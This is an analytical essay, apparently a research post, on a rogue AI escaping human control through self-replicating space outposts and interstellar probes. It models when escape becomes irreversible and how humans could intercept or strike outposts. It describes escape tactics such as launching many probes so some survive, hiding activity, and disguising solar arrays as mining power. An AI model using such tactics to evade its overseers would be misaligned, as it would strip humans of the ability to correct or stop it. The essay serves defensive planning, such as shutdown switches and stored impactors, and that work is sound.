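Ivliev argues that probes would not need to replicate themselves perfectly, because they could rely on repairs, scavenging and modular spares, and only well-developed sites would launch new ones. This would make the early years easier, but those sites would eventually have to make every part themselves. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, caution that a useful self-copying machine would need considerable computing power and very sophisticated manufacturing.

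Raw materials should be less of a problem. Ellery cites observations of debris falling onto burned-out stars within about 650 light-years. Like the asteroids in our solar system, the debris is mostly oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, with little carbon or nitrogen. A probe would probably find plenty of metal and rock but, like a factory on the Moon, might have trouble making plastics and lubricants.

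### Chasing a probe

Suppose a probe leaves at speed v₁, and humans send a faster pursuer at speed v₂ after a delay of T years. After t years, the probe has covered v₁t and the pursuer v₂(t − T). The two distances are equal when the pursuer catches up, which happens at

distance = v₁ × v₂ × T ÷ (v₂ − v₁)

If speeds are fractions of light speed and T is in years, the answer is in light-years. The table gives results for a probe travelling at 0.1 of light speed with a ten-year lead, ignoring the time either craft needs to speed up or slow down.

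| Pursuer's speed | Catches the probe after | Years since the probe left | Before Proxima Centauri? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 6 light-years | 60 | no |
| 0.15 | 3 light-years | 30 | yes |
| 0.2 | 2 light-years | 20 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1.25 light-years | 12.5 | yes |

A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would take about 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri, 4.24 light-years away. A pursuer launched 10 years later would have to fly faster than 0.131 of light speed to catch it before it arrived. A pursuer launched 30 years later would need to exceed about 0.34 of light speed, and after about 38 years even a laser beam sent from Earth would not reach the probe before it arrived.

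The pursuer has a large advantage because it does not have to stop. A 10 kg interceptor travelling at 0.2 of light speed would carry only about a third as much energy as a probe that cruised at 0.1 of light speed and braked with a fission rocket to deliver 10 kg.

Humans could also attack after the probe had arrived. The pursuer travelling at 0.12 of light speed would be too slow to catch the probe in flight, but it would reach Proxima Centauri only about three years after it. If the probe's industry grew as slowly as the lunar factory in the NASA study, it would hardly have begun by then. If the industry doubled every six months, it would be almost 60 times its original size and probably spread over several sites. The pursuer would have to find those sites as it flew past.

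### Finding it, hitting it and sending more

A coasting probe would be very hard to find because it would give off almost no light or heat. Even if humans knew its direction to within an arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree), its position two light-years away would be uncertain by about 90 million km. The probe could also change course. Changing its sideways speed by one meter per second would move it 315,000 km off its original path in ten years.

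Braking might make a probe detectable. Ellery cites estimates that telescopes could detect light from an antimatter engine about 100 light-years away and radio waves from a magnetic sail about 1,000 light-years away. X-rays from a fusion engine would be detectable from only about one light-year away, so observers on Earth could not use them to detect a probe arriving at even the nearest star.

After finding the probe, the pursuer would need very little material to destroy it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that their probe could survive the blast of a hand grenade, about 800,000 joules. If the pursuer closed in at a tenth of the speed of light, a grain of two micrograms would strike with that much energy. A tonne of such grains, spread one per square meter, would cover a disk about 800 km wide. The pursuer would still have to place the disk in the probe's path, and would have about half a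 minute to do so if it first saw the probe from a million kilometers away.

An AI could improve its chances by sending many probes in different directions, a tactic that Armstrong and Sandberg suggest for any group fleeing a stronger one. If it sent 100, humans would need a 99.3% chance of stopping each one to have an even chance of stopping them all. If that chance were 90%, about ten would get away. The tactic depends on small replicators, since sending 100 probes of 6,300 tonnes each would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about 450 years.

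Armstrong and Sandberg think a dominant group could best prevent escapes by being first to fill most of the reachable universe with "police probes" that would do nothing unless someone tried to build there. This would require humans to release self-copying AI machines beyond their own reach. If those machines malfunctioned, humans would have caused the kind of escape they were trying to prevent.

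### What humans would lose

If one probe escaped but humans kept control of the solar system, the probe would not be an immediate danger to them. At a tenth of the speed of light, any spacecraft it sent back from Proxima Centauri would arrive more than 84 years after the probe had left. Industry in the solar system could grow throughout that time, while the probe would have to build its own from the little equipment it carried.

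However, humans could permanently lose other stars to a rogue AI that reached them first. Any probe humans later sent to Proxima Centauri would encounter an established industry, perhaps one able to destroy the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a large advantage for the first civilization to expand, because two or three generations of its probes could take nearly every star in the Galaxy.

Over such distances, speed matters more than a few years' lead. A human probe that left ten years later at 0.2 of light speed would overtake the AI's first probe two light-years out. *SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of research on extraterrestrial intelligence, describes a similar argument that the first probe to reach a star might be the most advanced. Humans who responded quickly might therefore reach most of the Galaxy before the AI, unless its next generation of probes was as fast as theirs.

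How bad it would be for a rogue AI to send probes to other stars depends on what people value. People who care mainly about those alive today would lose little, while anyone who cares about all the people who might one day live around other stars could lose a great deal. What the AI would gain also depends on its goals. An AI that wanted only to run a factory on Earth would gain nothing from a copy at Proxima Centauri.

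### Doubts about the machines

The fastest spacecraft so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached about 190 km/s, or 0.06% of the speed of light, as it fell toward the Sun. A 30-gram replicator is even further from anything that exists. The acorn is weak evidence that one is possible, because it grows in soil, air and water and doesn't need to refine metal or make chips.

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust as the other weak point. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing just over a billionth of a gram could destroy their probe, so they would send 40 probes to each galaxy for one to arrive. Dust is much denser inside the Galaxy than between galaxies, and they concede that launching at such speeds directly from the Sun may not be feasible because of it. A probe at a tenth of light speed would be in less danger, because the same grain would hit it with less than a thousandth of the energy.

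Copying errors look easier to control. Suppose a probe's description is as long as the NASA factory's, 272 billion bits, and one bit in a million is wrong in each stored copy. If the probe keeps three copies and takes a majority vote on every bit, about one wrong bit will remain. With five copies, only about one in 370,000 corrected descriptions will contain a wrong bit.

Some researchers have argued that errors would build up until the probes stopped working, or that some probes would evolve to prey on others. Ellery replies that with two offspring per probe, 24 generations would be enough to produce 424 billion machines, more than there are stars in the Galaxy. Good error correction could easily protect the instructions for that long. Physical parts are harder to protect from errors because each generation of tools must be as accurate as the last, and Ellery relies on careful measurement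 and calibration to achieve this.

An AI's goals could change even if every stored bit stayed the same. An AI that learns from experience would behave differently after centuries in a strange place, and its copies would be too far apart to correct one another. Ellery suggests storing the probe's programs in memory the probe cannot alter, but a probe that could not learn would cope badly with surprises. Armstrong and Sandberg would limit these changes by sending probes directly to distant targets, so that only one or two generations separated the first probe from the last.

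An AI that worried about its probes' goals changing might decide not to send any. Once a probe had left, humans could not stop it whether or not its goals changed, and they could not count on any new goals being better.

### Why no alien probes have turned up

If self-copying probes can work, it is puzzling that none are here. The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that the absence of aliens on Earth means no civilization has spread through the Galaxy. Tipler applied the argument to probes in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1981). According to Centauri Dreams, probes spreading even at Voyager's speed could have reached every star in the Galaxy within 2 billion years, and the Galaxy is several times older than that.

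The puzzle extends to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes traveling at half the speed of light could have reached our galaxy from 2.6 million others if they had set out 2 billion years ago. The astronomer David Kipping has modeled such probes as infections spreading from galaxy to galaxy, according to Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*.

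The probes may be missing because they cannot be made to work or because nobody was there to build them. If they cannot be made to work, a rogue AI would probably fail too, but if nobody was there to build them, an AI from Earth could succeed. Tipler and Ellery favor the second explanation, and Ivliev also thinks that no nearby civilization reached the necessary stage.

Other explanations don't require either. Sagan and Newman thought that wise civilizations would refrain from building self-copying probes, but every civilization would have to refrain, since a single exception could fill the Galaxy. The physicist Geoffrey Landis suggested that settlement might spread unevenly and leave large regions empty, perhaps including ours. Ellery replies that this applies to settlers, who may stop when they are comfortable, but not to machines that keep copying themselves. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues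 that probes, like living species, would face many dangers and that most lines would not spread far. A reply to Tipler in Physics Today objected that people know too little about alien societies to build theories about them.

Probes might also be in the solar system unnoticed. Spacecraft have mapped the Moon at a resolution of half a meter without finding any, but Ellery notes that spotting a human-sized object on an asteroid would take images about five times as sharp, and nobody has surveyed the asteroids that closely. This weakens Ivliev's argument in particular, because he expects probes to be small and quiet yet treats the lack of sightings as evidence that none came.

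If civilizations are rare, the fact that no alien probes have been seen is weaker evidence that self-copying probes cannot work. Suppose someone initially thinks it 50% likely that they can work. If working probes would have had a 50% chance of arriving here and being noticed, the lack of any sighting lowers the estimate to 33%. If civilizations are so rare that the chance was only 10%, the estimate falls only to 47%.

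The absence of any sign of aliens also gives little reassurance about AI takeover. Some writers suggest that civilizations disappear because their own AI destroys them, but Ellery points out that probes could keep spreading after their makers were gone. A rogue AI could have sent probes too, so AI takeover explains this absence only if such AIs usually stay at home or fail to make the journey.

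## When escape becomes irreversible

The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer reverse an AI's escape. People could easily miss it. Suppose an outpost on an asteroid secretly begins to copy itself in 2040, and by 2044 there are too many copies for anyone to destroy. Astronomers notice the extra heat in 2046, and the AI first harms someone in 2055 but never tries to rule the Earth. The point of no return came in 2044, two years before the discovery and eleven years before the harm.

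Harm and detection could also come before escape becomes irreversible. An AI that hijacked satellites to disrupt navigation would do harm and reveal itself at once, but humans could still defeat it. An AI might even take over a government for a month and then lose control of it.

### How writers on AI risk use the term

Much of the discussion goes back to a 2020 post by Kokotajlo, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He defined the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly. He defined it this way because someone choosing a career that takes years to have an effect needs to know when it will be too late to help, which may be long before an AI takes over.

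In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still locked up, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to release their own. In another, weaker AIs earn so much money that nobody can win political support for slowing down. In a third, AI persuasion tools have divided people so badly that governments can't take the risk seriously. No AI has taken over in any of these cases. He also allowed that people might lose their influence gradually, and that this might already have begun.

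Kokotajlo returned to the idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, arguing that the point of no return could well come before world economic growth noticeably speeds up. In a later review of that post, he stood by it and wrote that most of the risk comes from such scenarios.

A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. For example, a net that can absorb a momentum of 49 kg·m/s can catch a 1 kg ball during the first five seconds of its fall, while a net twice as strong can catch it during the first ten. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had always meant the term relative to a particular group of people and the influence they have now. For an AI in space, the point of no return depends on how many outposts humans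 can destroy and how soon they can start.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead places the point of no return at the moment when an AI can reliably copy itself across the world's computers, because humans could then never restore their oversight. That may be too pessimistic, since other AI systems might hunt down the copies. The essay *ai timelines and points of no return* distinguishes a hard point, when AI systems can stop humans from turning them off, from a soft one, when humans could still turn them off but no longer have the political will. It predicts that the soft point will come first and be about as permanent. One commenter doubted that it would be as permanent, because political will can return. Another commenter put the point of no return at the moment when even the people in charge can no longer find out that an AI is misaligned, or can no longer act on it.

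Official definitions of loss of control disagree about whether humans could recover. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. In the International AI Safety Report, loss of control means there is "no clear path to regaining control." The European Union's code of practice includes cases where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they might regain the ability later. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people may be able to recover, but only if they have systems that can absorb failures and rebuild.

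*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss-of-control events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. The worst grade is for events that are both maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. An AI running quietly on an asteroid fits this scale badly, because it might be impossible to remove and yet harm nobody. Humans could lose any chance of recapturing it while keeping nearly all of their influence over the future.

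### Four thresholds

An escape into space involves at least four thresholds, and humans would need different means to reverse each of them.

| Threshold | Can humans reverse it? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose command | usually | retake the ground stations or keys, wait for the satellite to fall, or destroy it |
| The AI no longer needs supplies | only by force | destroy the equipment that is hardest to replace, such as a chip plant |
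| Sites multiply faster than humans can destroy them | only if human capacity then grows quickly too | many more weapons, probably including some built in space |
| The first probe leaves for another star | perhaps, for some decades | a faster pursuer, or an attack soon after the probe arrives |

Crossing the first threshold may not be permanent in a low enough orbit, because a satellite there falls once its propellant runs out. Below 300 km, the fall takes days to weeks, according to Forethought.

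It would be hard to tell when the second threshold had been crossed, because dependence on Earth would decline in stages, as Potapov expects. Suppose a lunar factory has a new chip plant and a 20-year supply of imported chips. If humans stopped all deliveries, they might wait most of those 20 years to learn whether the plant could replace the imports, and the AI might not know either.

Companies could bring this threshold closer without meaning to. Ivliev notes that SpaceX eventually hopes to make solar panels and radiators on the Moon and launch AI satellites from there with an electromagnetic catapult. The chips, however, would presumably come from Terafab, the plant that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced for Austin, Texas, in March 2026. About 80% of its planned output is for orbit. As long as lunar factories made everything except the chips, an AI that took over those factories would still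 need chips from Texas.

Ivliev also assumes that a civilization sending probes to other stars could still shut down each site the probes established. That would be difficult after the fourth threshold, since a shutdown order would take a century to reach a site 100 light-years away.

The thresholds need not come in this order. A company's lunar factory might become able to make all its own parts while still under human command, in which case humans would lose command last. A network of outposts with a large stock of chips might multiply faster than humans could destroy it while still depending on Earth for new ones. Humans could then wait for the chips to run out, even though they could not win by force. An AI might also launch a probe before it had a self-sufficient factory, and try to build one on arrival.

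The obedient factory is the most worrying case because the earlier thresholds would give humans no warning. If the factory had already spread to a hundred sites with its owners' approval, an AI that then stopped obeying would cross three thresholds on the same day. Stix and colleagues call it a "state of vulnerability" when AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction.

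### A race between growth and strikes

A simple model shows when outposts would become too numerous to destroy. Suppose the number of outposts, N, doubles every D years, and humans can destroy K of them a year. Without attacks, the outposts would add N × ln 2 ÷ D to their number each year, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Strikes therefore reduce the number only while

N < K × D ÷ ln 2

If the AI starts with one outpost and nobody attacks, the number reaches this limit after

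T = D × log₂(K × D ÷ ln 2)

If humans can destroy 20 outposts a year and the number of outposts doubles every year, escape becomes irreversible at about 29 outposts, which the AI reaches after 4.9 years. If the number doubles every three years, the threshold is about 87, and the AI reaches it after 19 years.

| Doubling time | 1 destroyed a year | 20 destroyed a year | 200 destroyed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
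| 6 months | too late from the start | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 year | 6 months | 4.9 years | 8.2 years |
| 2 years | 3.1 years | 11.7 years | 18.3 years |
| 3 years | 6.3 years | 19.3 years | 29.3 years |

The two-year row matches the doubling time in NASA's 1980 factory design. The strike figures are hypothetical. The DART impactor cost $325 million, so 20 strikes a year at that price would cost $6.5 billion annually, even if every one succeeded.

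The outposts' doubling time matters much more than the number of weapons. Each time humans double their strike capacity, they gain only one more doubling time. If the outposts double every year, humans would need twice as many weapons to gain one year and 32 times as many to gain five.

Starting late would also make the outposts much harder to eliminate. If the outposts doubled every year and humans made 20 strikes a year, an attack that began after four years would face 16 outposts. It would take 14 months and have to destroy about 23, because the outposts would keep copying themselves during the attack. An attack that began after 4.8 years would face 28 outposts, take almost five more years and have to destroy 97. One that began after five years would never finish.

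### The last moment to decide

The limit is the latest time strikes can begin, but humans must decide to attack earlier. A strike on an asteroid might take about a year and a half if the impactors were already in storage, or six years if engineers had to design them first. The last useful moment to decide is therefore T minus that delay.

If the number of outposts doubled every year and humans could make 20 strikes a year, those with stored impactors would have to decide to strike within 3.4 years of the first outpost beginning to copy itself. There would be about ten outposts by then. Without stored impactors, humans would have to decide 14 months before the copying began. If the number of outposts doubled every three years, even humans who had prepared nothing would have about 13 years to decide.

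In the fast case, storing impactors gains humans 4.5 years. They would need about 23 times as many strikes a year to gain the same time through greater strike capacity alone. Having a few weapons ready therefore probably matters more in this scenario than being able to build many later.

Humans could use that time only if they noticed the outposts early enough. Suppose telescopes detect the outposts only once there are 16. If the number doubles every year, it reaches 16 after four years, which is too late to decide even with stored impactors. If it doubles every three years, it reaches 16 after 12 years, and humans would still have more than a year to decide even if they had nothing ready.

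An AI might be able to disguise its activity in space for a while. In the online debate about humanity's long-term future, the person who proposed the three stages suggested that an asteroid mining company could say its growing number of solar panels was there to power the mine. Very thin panels would also be nearly invisible from Earth when edge-on. But he thought there was only about a 20% chance that anyone could keep up such a disguise, and even then not for long.

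### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every outpost can build another without help from Earth. At 99% closure, where 1% of each outpost's mass must be imported, an AI with 10 tonnes of imported parts could build only ten more 100-tonne outposts, for a total of 11. It would never reach the limit of 29, even if no one attacked it.

The model also treats all outposts as equal targets, although losing its only chip plant would hurt the AI far more than losing any other site. But humans must find every outpost. If they destroyed all but one, and that one could copy itself, the race would start again, and with annual doubling they would have another 4.9 years to find it.

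Strike capacity (K) would also change. It might fall as outposts spread to more distant asteroids or learned to defend themselves, or it might grow. If K doubled every two years while the outposts doubled every year, the limit would be twice as high, about 58 outposts for humans who could initially destroy 20 a year. If K doubled as fast as the outposts, there would be no limit. Humans who started with a capacity of 20 a year against 1,000 outposts would still win in the model, but it would take them 50 years.

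Rockets from Earth alone could hardly sustain such growth for long. Humans would probably need their own self-reproducing industry in space, and AI systems to run it. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* similarly argues that AI systems defending humanity may have to occupy space to keep others from using it against them. A reader replied that structures in space are easy to destroy, even from Earth. That would make both the AI's outposts and human factories in space vulnerable. Humans would also have to rely on AI systems far from Earth to stay loyal for decades.

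### Whether space brings the moment forward

One could conclude that space makes the point of no return come earlier, because a small success that nobody notices can become permanent. But one could also conclude that space makes no difference, because any AI able to build such outposts could become independent on Earth sooner and would already have won there.

| | Space brings it forward | The AI would already have won on Earth |
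|---|---|---|
| AI ability | can run an industry without people, but cannot hold territory against armies | can do both |
| Closure | complete, or almost complete with a large stockpile, starting from a seed small enough to launch | complete, and achieved first on Earth |
| Warning | humans notice late or have no weapons ready | makes little difference |
| Before launch | check cargo, require shutdown switches and store impactors | keep such an AI from being built or released; launch rules matter little |
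| After launch | attack within a few years, while there are few outposts | too late to matter |

The disagreement is largely about time. An outpost would help an AI during the period when it could supply itself but not yet defeat every army, provided that period was long enough for the outpost to multiply. NASA's lunar factory would need almost 14 years, including setup, to grow faster than 20 strikes a year could destroy it. If AI systems on Earth went from self-sufficient to unbeatable in two years, the factory would not have made its first copy, and the second conclusion would be right. If governments slowed AI development so that the period lasted 20 years, the first conclusion would be much more plausible. Faster machines would let outposts multiply sooner, but they would also speed up an AI's growth on Earth.

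Kokotajlo's examples support the second conclusion in one respect. If nobody can align a superhuman AI and several groups are about to release one, the chance to prevent a disaster may be gone before any of these systems considers leaving Earth, and inspecting rockets would then come too late.

The second conclusion is weaker if an AI inherits a lunar factory that a company has already built, or if a faction builds one openly as a business. In both cases, the useful measures come before launch. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the permissions and tools it needs for its task. A lunar factory that makes solar panels does not need its own chip plant, and its owners could keep chip production on Earth.

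Earlier precautions would also give humans more than one chance to stop an AI. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes several layers of protection against uncontrolled copying by self-copying machines, modeled on the way the Royal Navy defends its ships from aircraft. The navy uses fighters against distant attackers, then long-range missiles, short-range missiles and finally guns. For an outpost, the layers might be a shutdown switch, a dependence on imported chips and a few stored impactors. An AI would have to defeat every layer, but the layers would protect humans much less if one AI had helped design them all.

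Leicht expects companies to settle many of the physical details of computing in orbit within the next few years, when they design the chips for the satellites and build the launch sites. Governments that want a switch in those chips would have to ask for it then, years before anyone knows whether a refuge in space is possible.
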